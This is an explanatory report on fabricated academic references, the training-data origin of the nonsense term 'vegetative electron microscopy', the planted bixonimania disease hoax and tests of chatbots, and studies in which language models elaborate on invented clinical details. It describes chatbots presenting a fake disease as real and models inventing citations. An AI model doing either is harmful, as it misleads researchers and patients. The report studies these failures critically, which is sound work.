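| Material checked | Flagged by software | Confirmed as invented |
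|---|---|---|
| Five large publishers, 2025 | 100 most suspicious papers | 65 papers |
| Language technology conferences, 2024–2025 | 2,950 papers | 295 papers |
| Computing education, 2021–2026 | 464 references | 30 references |
| Surveys about language models, first audit | 939 references | None |
| Surveys about language models, second audit | 326 references | 13 references |

A raw count of flags is therefore almost useless as an estimate. As with AI-text detectors, false positives matter most when what is being counted is rare. Auditors need to check a sample of the flagged references by hand, and they should separate references they searched for but did not find from those they failed to look up.

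The two large audits meet this standard fairly well. Zhao and colleagues extracted some of their arXiv references from PDFs, but subtracting their baseline removes extraction errors as long as these did not become more common. Topaz and colleagues used structured reference data and tested their results, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that their letter lacked "considerable details about the methods".

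### How Google Scholar lists papers nobody wrote

Someone who doubts a reference will often look it up in Google Scholar. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* why an invented paper may be listed there. Google Scholar reads the reference lists of the papers it indexes and tries to link each reference to a known work. When it cannot, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labeled "[CITATION]" and usually without a link to a text. This is useful for old books and print-only reports, but an invented paper can get an entry in the same way, with a count of the papers that cite it.

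Tay, a librarian, investigated one non-existent paper with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so if those dates are right, people probably made the original mistake by copying or misremembering a reference. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It answered that the paper existed and linked, as its source, to a journal's web page that only cited the paper. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

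Citing papers that do not exist is a form of circular citation with no original source. One paper cites a nonexistent work, Google Scholar creates an entry from the citation, and the next author takes the entry as evidence that the work exists and cites it again. Each new citation makes the entry look more trustworthy. Tay warns that the work's details can also spread to library search systems, which may offer to order a copy.

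Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them.

The problem also affects the audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so their method would miss the fabricated references that the most papers had cited. Topaz and colleagues also searched Google Scholar before calling a reference fabricated, so they would have missed some too unless they excluded citation-only entries.

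OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create entries of this kind, which makes them better places to check. But a real paper may be missing from both, and a program that matches titles loosely may link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

It is less clear whether later models learn these references from their training data. Zhao and colleagues expect them to, because developers train models on the same open-access papers. Tay doubts that any single invented reference appears often enough to have an effect, and knows of no study that has tested this. İlter suggests using chimeric references as markers, since their odd combinations of title, author and number would make copies easy to trace.

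### Systematic reviews and clinical guidelines

Doctors rarely read every study on a treatment. They rely on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question by a fixed procedure, and on guidelines based on those reviews. A citation of an invented study in either could affect how patients are treated.

There is one direct claim that citations of nonexistent papers have begun to spread. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that other papers already cite some of the 18 fabricated works in the surgical paper, and that some "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care". The University of Eastern Finland says the same. Neither names a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fabricated works influenced a conclusion or were only mentioned in an introduction.

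A properly conducted systematic review has a safeguard against citing nonexistent studies, because the reviewers must obtain each study and extract its results. Introductions and less formal reviews have no such step. Topaz and colleagues found that review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain fabricated references, but that category includes many reviews that are not systematic.

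Policy documents have contained invented references. Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends, and Zhao and colleagues point to reports of fake citations in a US government report on children's health.

Bad papers that do exist have spread further than nonexistent ones. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, which found that clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite them. Reviewers who ask only for a full text would not exclude these papers, because they can be downloaded and read. The same was true of the made-up research on bixonimania, which a since-retracted paper cited.

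Fears that a guideline has recommended a treatment because of a non-existent paper, or that a patient has suffered as a result, remain unconfirmed. Topaz reasonably warns that fabricated references will compromise the evidence clinicians rely on, but gives no example. Researchers could test this by running the reference lists of current guidelines through the same checks and reading the passages around any invented references.

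### Real papers cited for something they do not say

Suppose a herbal guide says that a dose is safe for children and cites a real trial in which every patient was an adult. The title, authors and DOI are all correct, so a program that checks whether papers exist will pass the reference. To catch the mistake, someone has to get the paper, perhaps by paying for it, find out who took part in the trial and decide whether the results apply to children. Experts may disagree about whether they do.

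Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a "bigger and more important problem" than wholly invented ones. Zhao and colleagues think misused references are more common and harder to detect than non-existent ones, but neither they nor Topaz and colleagues measured misuse.

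People were misusing references long before chatbots. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. Language models make it easy to add more such references, and better search tools do not necessarily prevent this. Academic search assistants such as Consensus and Undermind first retrieve papers from a database. In a typical design, the model can then cite only the labels of the retrieved papers, and ordinary code checks each label and fills in the reference. This design leaves the model almost no opportunity to invent a paper, but the model can still misread one.

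In a small test of those two tools, Tay extracted 100 references and found none that were invented, although some had minor errors such as a wrong year. Tay did not test whether the papers supported what the tools had written about them.

Demanding more references from an ordinary chatbot may only change the kind of error it makes. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, produce 36 academic-style documents. The systems gave more invalid references when citation requirements were stricter, and more often made unsupported claims when the instructions left citations open.

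### Checks before publication

Several publishers and conferences now screen reference lists before accepting a paper. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool for all the journals it owns. Frontiers built its own tool and told Naddaf and Quill that it flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though not all of the flagged problems are genuine. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, checks suspicious references by hand. In January 2026, she rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions because they contained fake references.

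Checking for invented citations still takes a lot of human work. For ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and passed 9,000 on for manual checking. The organisers rejected the papers in which they found invented references but did not say how many there were.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had serious problems, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works that could not be found.

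| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test was small, and some of the errors came from extracting references from PDFs. But even a far better tool would raise many false alarms, because invented references are rare. Suppose a tool caught every invented reference and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones. In a batch of 100,000 references at the PubMed Central rate estimated by Zhao and colleagues, it would flag 270 invented references and almost 1,000 real ones. An editor can use such a tool to decide which references to look up, but should not reject a paper on its result alone.

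Penalties are becoming harsher. Tay reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, that they did not check what a language model wrote. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. The chair of arXiv's computer science section announced this on X and confirmed it to *Nature*. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects authors when a checking tool is wrong, but it may also spare those with only one or two bad references, who are the majority of authors with any.

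Sakai and colleagues advise against punishing authors solely for citing a non-existent reference, because they may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

Opinions also differ on what to do about papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argue in a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, since its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, and would otherwise correct it. David Resnik, of the US National Institutes of Health, takes a similar view.

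For a safety-critical text, Topaz's rule seems better, provided someone applies it. Retracting a sound drug trial because of one bad reference in its introduction would deprive doctors of real evidence. But an editor has to read the paper to decide what a reference supports, and publishers had not acted on more than 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit.

Journal editors can also cite papers that do not exist. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* after the journal's editors, who wrote it, could not explain how several fake references had got into it.

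## The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy"

Several language models have reproduced the meaningless technical term "vegetative electron microscopy". This is the clearest public case of models learning an error from their training data, although some of the steps are still guesswork. It is unclear whether models also learn invented references this way.

The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, in which an instrument sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a sample and builds a picture of its surface from the electrons that come back. Biologists use "vegetative" to describe plant growth, and bacteria that are growing rather than lying dormant as spores, but no type of electron microscopy has that name.

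### About two dozen papers

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* gives the early history. The phrase appeared in a 2022 Springer Nature paper about removing ibuprofen from waste water. In November of that year, a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed it out on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. The chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for research fraud. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more papers with the phrase, most by authors from Iran.

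By February 2025, the search had found nearly two dozen papers containing the phrase. In April, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) put the number at 22.

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, but its notice also mentioned compromised peer review and irrelevant references, so the odd wording may not have been decisive. The Swiss publisher MDPI corrected another paper by changing "vegetative" to "scanning".

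Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which appeared in a February 2024 review of uses for agricultural waste. The journal's editor-in-chief called it a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This makes little sense, because the sample was cellulose that bacteria had produced from date syrup. A commenter on the Language Hat blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* found that the sentence containing the phrase only summarised an earlier study. Another commenter said that study had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier had issued a correction by April 2025.

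Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing has since retracted nearly 100 conference papers after someone flagged phrases such as "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes". These apparently meant smart grids and smart homes.

### A bad scan or a missing dot

Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article on bacteria, printed in two columns. On one line, the left column ends with "vegetative", from a sentence about the cell wall, and the right column has "electron microscopy". If the software that converts the scanned page into text misses the gap between the columns, it reads straight across and joins the words into one phrase.

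Snoswell and colleagues point to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* in which lines were merged this way. A Google search for the phrase brings up the 1959 article, which suggests that Google's digital copy contains the merged line.

The other explanation came from Reddit users and readers of Retraction Watch. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot in Persian script, because the letter for *b* has one dot and the letter for *y* has two. A typing mistake, or a program that misread the letter, could therefore turn "scanning" into "vegetative" in an English translation.

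Several facts support this second explanation. Most of the papers have Iranian authors, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. A Language Hat commenter noticed that some papers print "vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". SEM stands for scanning electron microscope, so whoever wrote the original text probably had the right instrument in mind.

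Magazinov also wondered whether an AI model had picked up the merged line and reproduced it in text that other authors then plagiarised. That could explain later papers, but it is unlikely to explain the 2017 one, because language models could not yet write a convincing methods section.

Some commenters suspected paraphrasing software instead. Paper mills use it to disguise copied text by swapping words for synonyms, which produces what researchers call tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) gives the example of "herbal Language Processing" for natural language processing. But "vegetative" is not a synonym of "scanning", so this explanation fits the phrase poorly.

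The translation slip best explains the early Iranian papers. The bad scan matters more for the language models, because the researchers who tested them used text from the scanned articles. Snoswell and colleagues regard the two errors as unrelated and their combination as a remarkable coincidence. One Language Hat commenter suggested that the errors could be connected, because a translator who doubted the phrase could have searched for it, found the garbled 1959 text and concluded that the term existed. Nobody has evidence of this, but people do check unfamiliar terms this way.

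### The completion test

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, all at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave each model a snippet from the original papers and checked whether it continued the text with the nonsense term or something more sensible.

This works because a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the separate steps:

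P(vegetative electron microscopy) = P(vegetative) × P(electron, after "vegetative") × P(microscopy, after "vegetative electron")

Each probability also depends on the snippet that comes before. The middle factor, the probability of "electron" after "vegetative", is the most revealing. In ordinary English, "vegetative" is followed by words such as "cell" or "growth", so "electron" should be extremely unlikely. A model that rates it highly was probably trained on text containing the two words together.

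The researchers published a screenshot for one version of GPT-3.5. The model's 17 most likely completions all gave the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. Sampling between two options at those odds would produce the less likely one about three times in ten.

| Model | Released | Produced the phrase? | Main training text, where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | No | Wikipedia and a collection of books |
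| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes, consistently | Common Crawl, Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-3.5 (instruct version) | 2023 | Yes | Not disclosed in detail |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Yes | Not disclosed in detail |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Yes | Not disclosed in detail |

The change between GPT-2 and GPT-3 led the researchers to identify Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation has been collecting since 2007, as the "most likely vector". Common Crawl supplied 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's corpus and was used in two thirds of the language models developed between 2019 and 2023, according to a Mozilla report cited in *The triumph of the data raccoons* (2026). Its wide use could also explain why a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, produced the same phrase.

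Nobody at Common Crawl was likely to catch the error. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) reports that the crawling is almost entirely automated and that Common Crawl deliberately does little curation, so that researchers can use the data for many purposes. Developers who train models on the archive have to clean the data themselves, and a filter for spam or hate speech would be unlikely to reject an article about bacteria.

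### What the test cannot settle

Press coverage made the finding sound more certain than it was. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* opens by saying that researchers had found the source of the error, but later calls Common Crawl only the likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* says the team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory.

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in more than its use of Common Crawl, which weakens the comparison. It was over 100 times larger, and larger models memorise more of the rare text in their corpora. The phrase might have been in GPT-2's training data without the model memorising it. GPT-3's corpus also included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI never published, and one of them could conceivably have contained a digitised volume of an old journal. BERT is a poor comparison because its developers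 built it to fill in missing words, not to continue a text.

Even if Common Crawl was the source, the exact document is unknown. Freethink describes the archive as a collection of HTML text. Scanned articles are usually online as PDF files, so the merged line would probably also have had to appear on a web page, perhaps in a digital library's plain-text copy. The Iranian abstracts fit this description more easily because journals normally put abstracts on their web pages. In one Iranian paper from 2020, readers of Retraction Watch found the phrase in the web version of the abstract but not in the PDF. The use of snippets from the 1950s papers favours the scans, but GPT-3's training data may have included the phrase from both sources.

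*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study from November 2026, gives an example of firmer proof that text reached a training corpus. It follows pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb, an open training corpus, that came from two crawls containing 36 of the pages. They found one, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's capture to the second. The other 35 were missing, so a page's presence in Common Crawl is not enough to show that it reached a training corpus.

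No outsider can do the same for GPT-3, because OpenAI has not released its filtered version of Common Crawl. According to Freethink, the Australian team could name Common Crawl only because OpenAI had mentioned it in its GPT-3 paper. For models with open corpora, tools such as *OLMoTrace* (2025) can match a model's output to its training text.

The test also covered few models, and the researchers seem to have published no separate paper or data. It would help to know how many snippets they tried and how often each model chose the nonsense term.

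Papers with the phrase became more common in the 2020s, after GPT-3 had learned it, and Snoswell and colleagues see a connection. But nobody has shown that a language model put the phrase into any particular paper. The ibuprofen paper came out before ChatGPT, although earlier writing tools existed. Translation software could have repeated the Persian slip, and authors could have copied the phrase from one another. There is good evidence that models learned the error and reproduced it in a test, but the claim that they returned it to the scientific literature is an inference.

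### Do current models still produce it?

Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the test on 2026 models. Snoswell and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the phrase "may now be permanently embedded" in AI systems, which goes further than their evidence. Developers train new models on new selections of text, so later models will not necessarily repeat the mistakes of earlier ones.

Newer models may also have been trained on news coverage of this error. If a user asks what vegetative electron microscopy is, a model trained on this coverage may well answer that it is nonsense. The Australian researchers instead tested what a model writes when it continues a passage without being asked about the phrase. The same model could explain the error correctly in one conversation and reproduce it in another.

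Repeating the test would be easy, but the results would be harder to interpret than the original ones. The phrase now appears in many articles about the phrase, so a model that completes it could have learned it from those rather than from the 1959 scan. To test whether the phrase still turns up in normal use, researchers would also need new snippets, such as ordinary methods sections that should continue with "scanning".

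### Why deleting the phrase would backfire

Deleting every document that contains the phrase from a training corpus would remove the faulty papers, but it would also remove documents that report or correct the error. These include the article by Snoswell and colleagues, as they point out, Retraction Watch's reports, the PubPeer comments, and any correction notice that quotes the wrong wording. They also include AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044*, which records the case in careful terms such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". The deletion might also remove the 1959 article, whose science is sound.

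A model trained on the remaining text would be less likely to write the phrase, but its training data would include no warning about the error. It would therefore lack that information if a user gave it a paper containing the phrase.

Replacing the phrase is worse, because software that changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" throughout the corpus would correct the Iranian abstracts but introduce into the exposés the false claim that scanning electron microscopy does not exist.

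A better filter has to distinguish documents that use the phrase from documents that discuss it. A person could sort a few hundred pages in a day or two, and a current language model could probably do most of the sorting. Publishers' screening tools already leave this judgement to people. The Problematic Paper Screener, built by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million articles a week for known suspicious phrases, now including this one, and a person checks the matches. These methods don't help with errors that nobody has noticed yet.

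### The same accident in a table of doses

The phrase has probably never hurt anyone. Readers who know the field will understand which microscope the author meant, and the phrase doesn't instruct other readers to do anything dangerous. It is also unusually easy to find, because almost every search result either contains the error or discusses it.

Similar errors in a safety-critical text could be much harder to notice. If a scanned herbal lists two plants side by side and software reads across the columns, it might attach the dose of a mild herb to the name of a strong one. In a field guide, the same error might join the description of a poisonous mushroom to cooking advice for an edible one. The resulting sentences would be grammatical and contain no phrase that looks out of place.

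A difference as small as the Persian dot can also cause a dosing error. The abbreviations for milligrams and micrograms, mg and mcg, differ by one letter, and confusing them changes a dose by a factor of a thousand. Searching a corpus for "5 mg" would not isolate such an error, because it would also return a vast number of correct statements about other drugs.

Shing-hon Lau, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink about a comparable worry with software. If a model learns faulty code that looks normal, it may put the same weakness into every program it helps write.

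The completion test could still be useful for doses, but researchers would need to start with the correct ones. They could take a few hundred from a pharmacopoeia, an official reference book on medicines. For each dose, they would give a model the sentence up to the number, then compare the probability of the correct figure with the probability of a figure ten or a thousand times larger. This would find doses that the model tends to get wrong, but it would rarely show where the errors came from, since the model could have generated them without seeing them in its training data.

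## The invented disease bixonimania

In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, began posting about an eyelid disease that she had made up. She called it bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. By the end of April several chatbots were describing it as real, and in November a medical journal did the same.

Osmanovic Thunström and her team planted the bixonimania error themselves, so its first appearances can be dated and its details matched to particular pages. By contrast, nobody can be sure which page language models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from. The bixonimania dates are evidence against the most common interpretation of the experiment, that companies had trained their models on the hoax.

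| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A post about bixonimania appears on the blogging site Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real, at least one of them apparently before the first preprint is online |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the journal *Cureus* calls bixonimania an emerging condition |
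| March 2026 | ChatGPT gives contradictory answers in a retest |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

### Two papers full of warnings

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to treat both as valuable sources. She also mentioned the disease in blogs, where she knew crawlers would find it.

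Anyone who reads the two preprints in full will find clear warnings that they are fabricated. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reports a diagnostic accuracy of 92% in its results section and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", with funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, which shares its name with a villain from *The Simpsons*. According to Osmanovic Thunström, Google Translate renders the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser".

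Other signs take some knowledge to notice. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. Dermatologists sort skin into six Fitzpatrick types, numbered I to VI, but the trial paper reports on types Q and Z. Its reference list includes articles about bixonimania dated 2023, before the word existed.

The abstract of the first preprint contains none of the jokes. It describes a rare disorder that affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people and a promising way to detect it. Apart from the wavelengths, little in it would look wrong to a person who reads only abstracts, or to a language model given only the top of a page. So the experiment is a better test of whether anyone reads the whole paper than of whether a chatbot can recognise an obvious joke.

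The papers also got past whatever screening the server, Preprints.org, carried out. It received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* on 15 April, approved it ten days later and put it online the next day. The second paper took two days. Both carried the server's standard notice that they had not been peer-reviewed.

### What the chatbots said

The main account of chatbots' answers about bixonimania is Chris Stokel-Walker's feature in *Nature*, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the answers. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers were responses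 to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Some retellings overstate how readily the chatbots diagnosed bixonimania. Homiletix, a personal blog, claims that anyone who typed in sore, itchy, red eyes would get that diagnosis. Osmanovic Thunström describes a much longer exchange. When she mentioned pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out and said that she spent a lot of time at a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot suggested several other conditions before it mentioned bixonimania, and an ordinary patient would probably have stopped asking by then.

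Some of the answers are also stronger evidence than others. Copilot's sentence contains no fact about the disease, and a model could have written it about any medical-sounding word in a user's question. Gemini's mention of blue light is stronger evidence, if the user had not brought it up first. Homiletix reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave a frequency of one in 90,000, the same figure as in the first preprint's abstract. A model is unlikely to produce that number by chance. The exchange that ended with the name bixonimania is also good evidence, if Osmanovic Thunström had not used the name earlier in the conversation.

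### Were the models trained on it?

Osmanovic Thunström thinks the hoax reached the models through their training data. She told Scientific American that most language models are built on Common Crawl, the public web archive that probably supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", and that whatever goes into it will come out as information. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its incident database, also attributes the answers directly to training data and the way chatbots generate responses. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated.

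Training is unlikely to explain the answers of April 2024. The first blog post was less than seven weeks old at the end of that month, and in that time a company would have had to collect it, train a model on it, test the model and release it. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so it could account for all of that month's answers only if they all came in the last five days, but *Nature*'s dates seem to put at least one answer before then.

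That leaves retrieval, and the blog posts are the most likely source of the earliest answers. Copilot was built on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Gemini could use Google's. Since nobody else had used the word, a search for it would have returned only the hoax. The source of ChatGPT's answers is less clear, because in April 2024 only paying users had web search. If its users had named the disease themselves, the model may have answered as though it were real, without any source.

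Osmanovic Thunström's account leaves open whether the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training or retrieved it from the web. She had expected some kind of filter to stop the blogs and preprints, and was surprised that the chatbots picked them up. She also mentions that today's systems take in information from the internet in real time. Her point about careless sourcing holds in either case, but taking down the pages would correct only the retrieved answers.

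Later models could well have trained on the hoax, since the preprints were online for almost two years. Several checks would help to settle the question:

- Common Crawl has a public index of the pages it has saved. Anyone can look up the addresses of the blog posts and preprints to see whether, and when, it captured them. A capture alone would not show that a page reached a training corpus.
- Researchers could ask about the disease with search switched off, using one model whose training data ends before March 2024 and another whose data ends in 2025. If only the newer one knew about blue light, it probably learned this in training.
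- For models with open corpora, they could search the corpus for "bixonimania", which should occur in no earlier text.
- Companies could check their logs to see which pages their chatbots fetched before answering. Outsiders cannot do this.

### The article in *Cureus*

The disease entered the peer-reviewed literature through a real study. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. *Cureus*, a journal owned by Springer Nature, published the study as *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*.

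The paper reported that patients with severe dark circles, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), spent an average of 6.6 hours at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for patients with mild ones. To explain this, the authors wrote in the discussion that bixonimania is "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". The false disease was useful to them because it seemed to support this finding.

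Given the preprint's contents, the authors who cited it probably never read it, though many reports treat this as proven. Nobody has shown how they found it. A chatbot or an ordinary search for blue light and eyelids could have turned it up. Because the preprint did exist, a reviewer would have had to open it to catch the problem, or wonder why a skin condition had a name ending in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric disorders.

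*Cureus* retracted the article sixteen months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the article, including one to "a fictitious disease", and states that the editors no longer have confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice does not question the measurements on the 250 patients, and deleting the sentence about bixonimania would not have changed them. But the two other irrelevant references gave the editors some reason to doubt how the authors had written the rest.

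Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more confident because they could find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal. This would be circular citation that ends in a chatbot's answer. The explanation is plausible, but it cannot account for the answers chatbots gave seven months before the article came out, and nobody seems to have compared answers from just before and just after publication.

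### The retest of March 2026

In March 2026, according to *Nature*, ChatGPT called bixonimania a probable hoax, then described it as real days later. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates the sceptical answer to 11 March and adds that ChatGPT still sometimes called the disease a "proposed subtype". Copilot called it "not widely recognized", which is true but wrongly suggests that a few doctors recognise it.

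ChatGPT's use of the word "subtype" suggests that it may have drawn on the *Cureus* article, which had not yet been retracted on 11 March. The article described bixonimania as a form of dark circles, whereas the preprints present it as a disease in its own right. The word is weak evidence, however, and a model could have produced the same description from the preprints' references to pigmentation around the eyes.

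The answer could have changed within days without any change in the model. Chatbots generate text partly at random, may run a search for one question but not the next, and respond differently to small changes in wording. Measuring improvement would require asking each system the same set of questions many times and reporting how often it treated the disease as real.

A retest now would be even less informative, because a chatbot that correctly calls bixonimania a hoax may have found the news coverage or the Wikipedia entry about it. To test whether chatbots have become less likely to accept an invented disease as real, researchers need a new one that nobody has written about.

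A follow-up experiment would also need a control, which the original lacked. The simplest would be to invent two similar diseases, post pages about only one, and ask chatbots about both. If the chatbots described both as real, the pages would not be the main cause. Without that comparison, no one can know how many of the 2024 answers depended on the planted text.

The result is also hard to extend to other medical errors. Bixonimania had no competing pages, whereas a false dose for a common drug would compete with thousands of pages giving the correct one. The closest equivalents are errors on obscure subjects, such as those for which chatbots may end up citing Grokipedia. And a person planned this error and spread it on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often language models produce errors that spread as widely.

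### Should researchers plant false medicine?

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had consulted physicians, patients and others to make the hoax as harmless as possible. She picked a mild, supposedly rare complaint and filled the papers with warnings. In an earlier hoax, on 1 April 2006, the *BMJ* described "motivational deficiency disorder", or extreme laziness, to mock the practice of inventing illnesses to sell treatments. The April Fools' Day date warned readers that the disease was fake.

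The preprints could still have caused harm, however. The first one tells doctors that bixonimania is easily mistaken for conjunctivitis and claims that most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an infected eye who got this advice from a chatbot might try the glasses first and see a doctor two weeks late. No such case is known, but a patient would have no reason to connect the delay with the experiment.

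The experiment harmed the *Cureus* authors, who lost a publication. They should have read what they cited, but they had not agreed to take part in a test, and the experiment was supposed to be about chatbots.

The length of the experiment is harder to defend than the idea. The chatbots had given their answers by the end of April 2024, but the papers stayed up until *Nature* reported on them two years later. Three days after that report, Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content", and it has also taken down the other preprint. Leaving them online did show that a journal would publish the disease as fact, which an earlier end would have missed. A fixed end date, agreed in advance with the server or an ethics board, would have limited the risk and still allowed some time for such a result to appear. The pages also didn't need to recommend a treatment.

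One argument for the experiment is that anyone with worse motives can do the same thing without asking a physician first. A company selling blue-light glasses, for example, could profit from an invented disease that its glasses supposedly cure. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London, called the episode "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates".

### Invented details in controlled tests

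Researchers can measure much of the same weakness without publishing anything false by putting the invention in the question. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short accounts of imaginary patients. Each contained one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and physicians checked the accounts. The researchers gave the accounts to six language models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

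They ran every case three ways: with normal settings, with a warning added to the prompt, and with the temperature at zero, which makes a model output the most probable next word instead of sampling among likely ones. This produced 5,400 answers.

| | Normal settings | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| Best model, GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |

The worst failure rate was about 83%, according to Medical Economics (2025). Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random sampling did not cause the failures.

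These figures provide part of the control that the bixonimania experiment lacked. No web page described the invented tests and diseases, yet with normal settings the models accepted them about two times in three. A chatbot asked directly about bixonimania in 2024 might therefore have called it a real condition even if Osmanovic Thunström had posted nothing about it. An answer clearly depended on the hoax only if it contained details from her pages or used the name when the user had not mentioned it.

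Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the hospital group where the researchers work, describes the warning as one line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. The warning cut the average failure rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half. But every case in the study contained a fabrication, so the study could not show whether the warning also made models reject genuine but rare details, which would matter to a doctor asking about a real but unusual disease.

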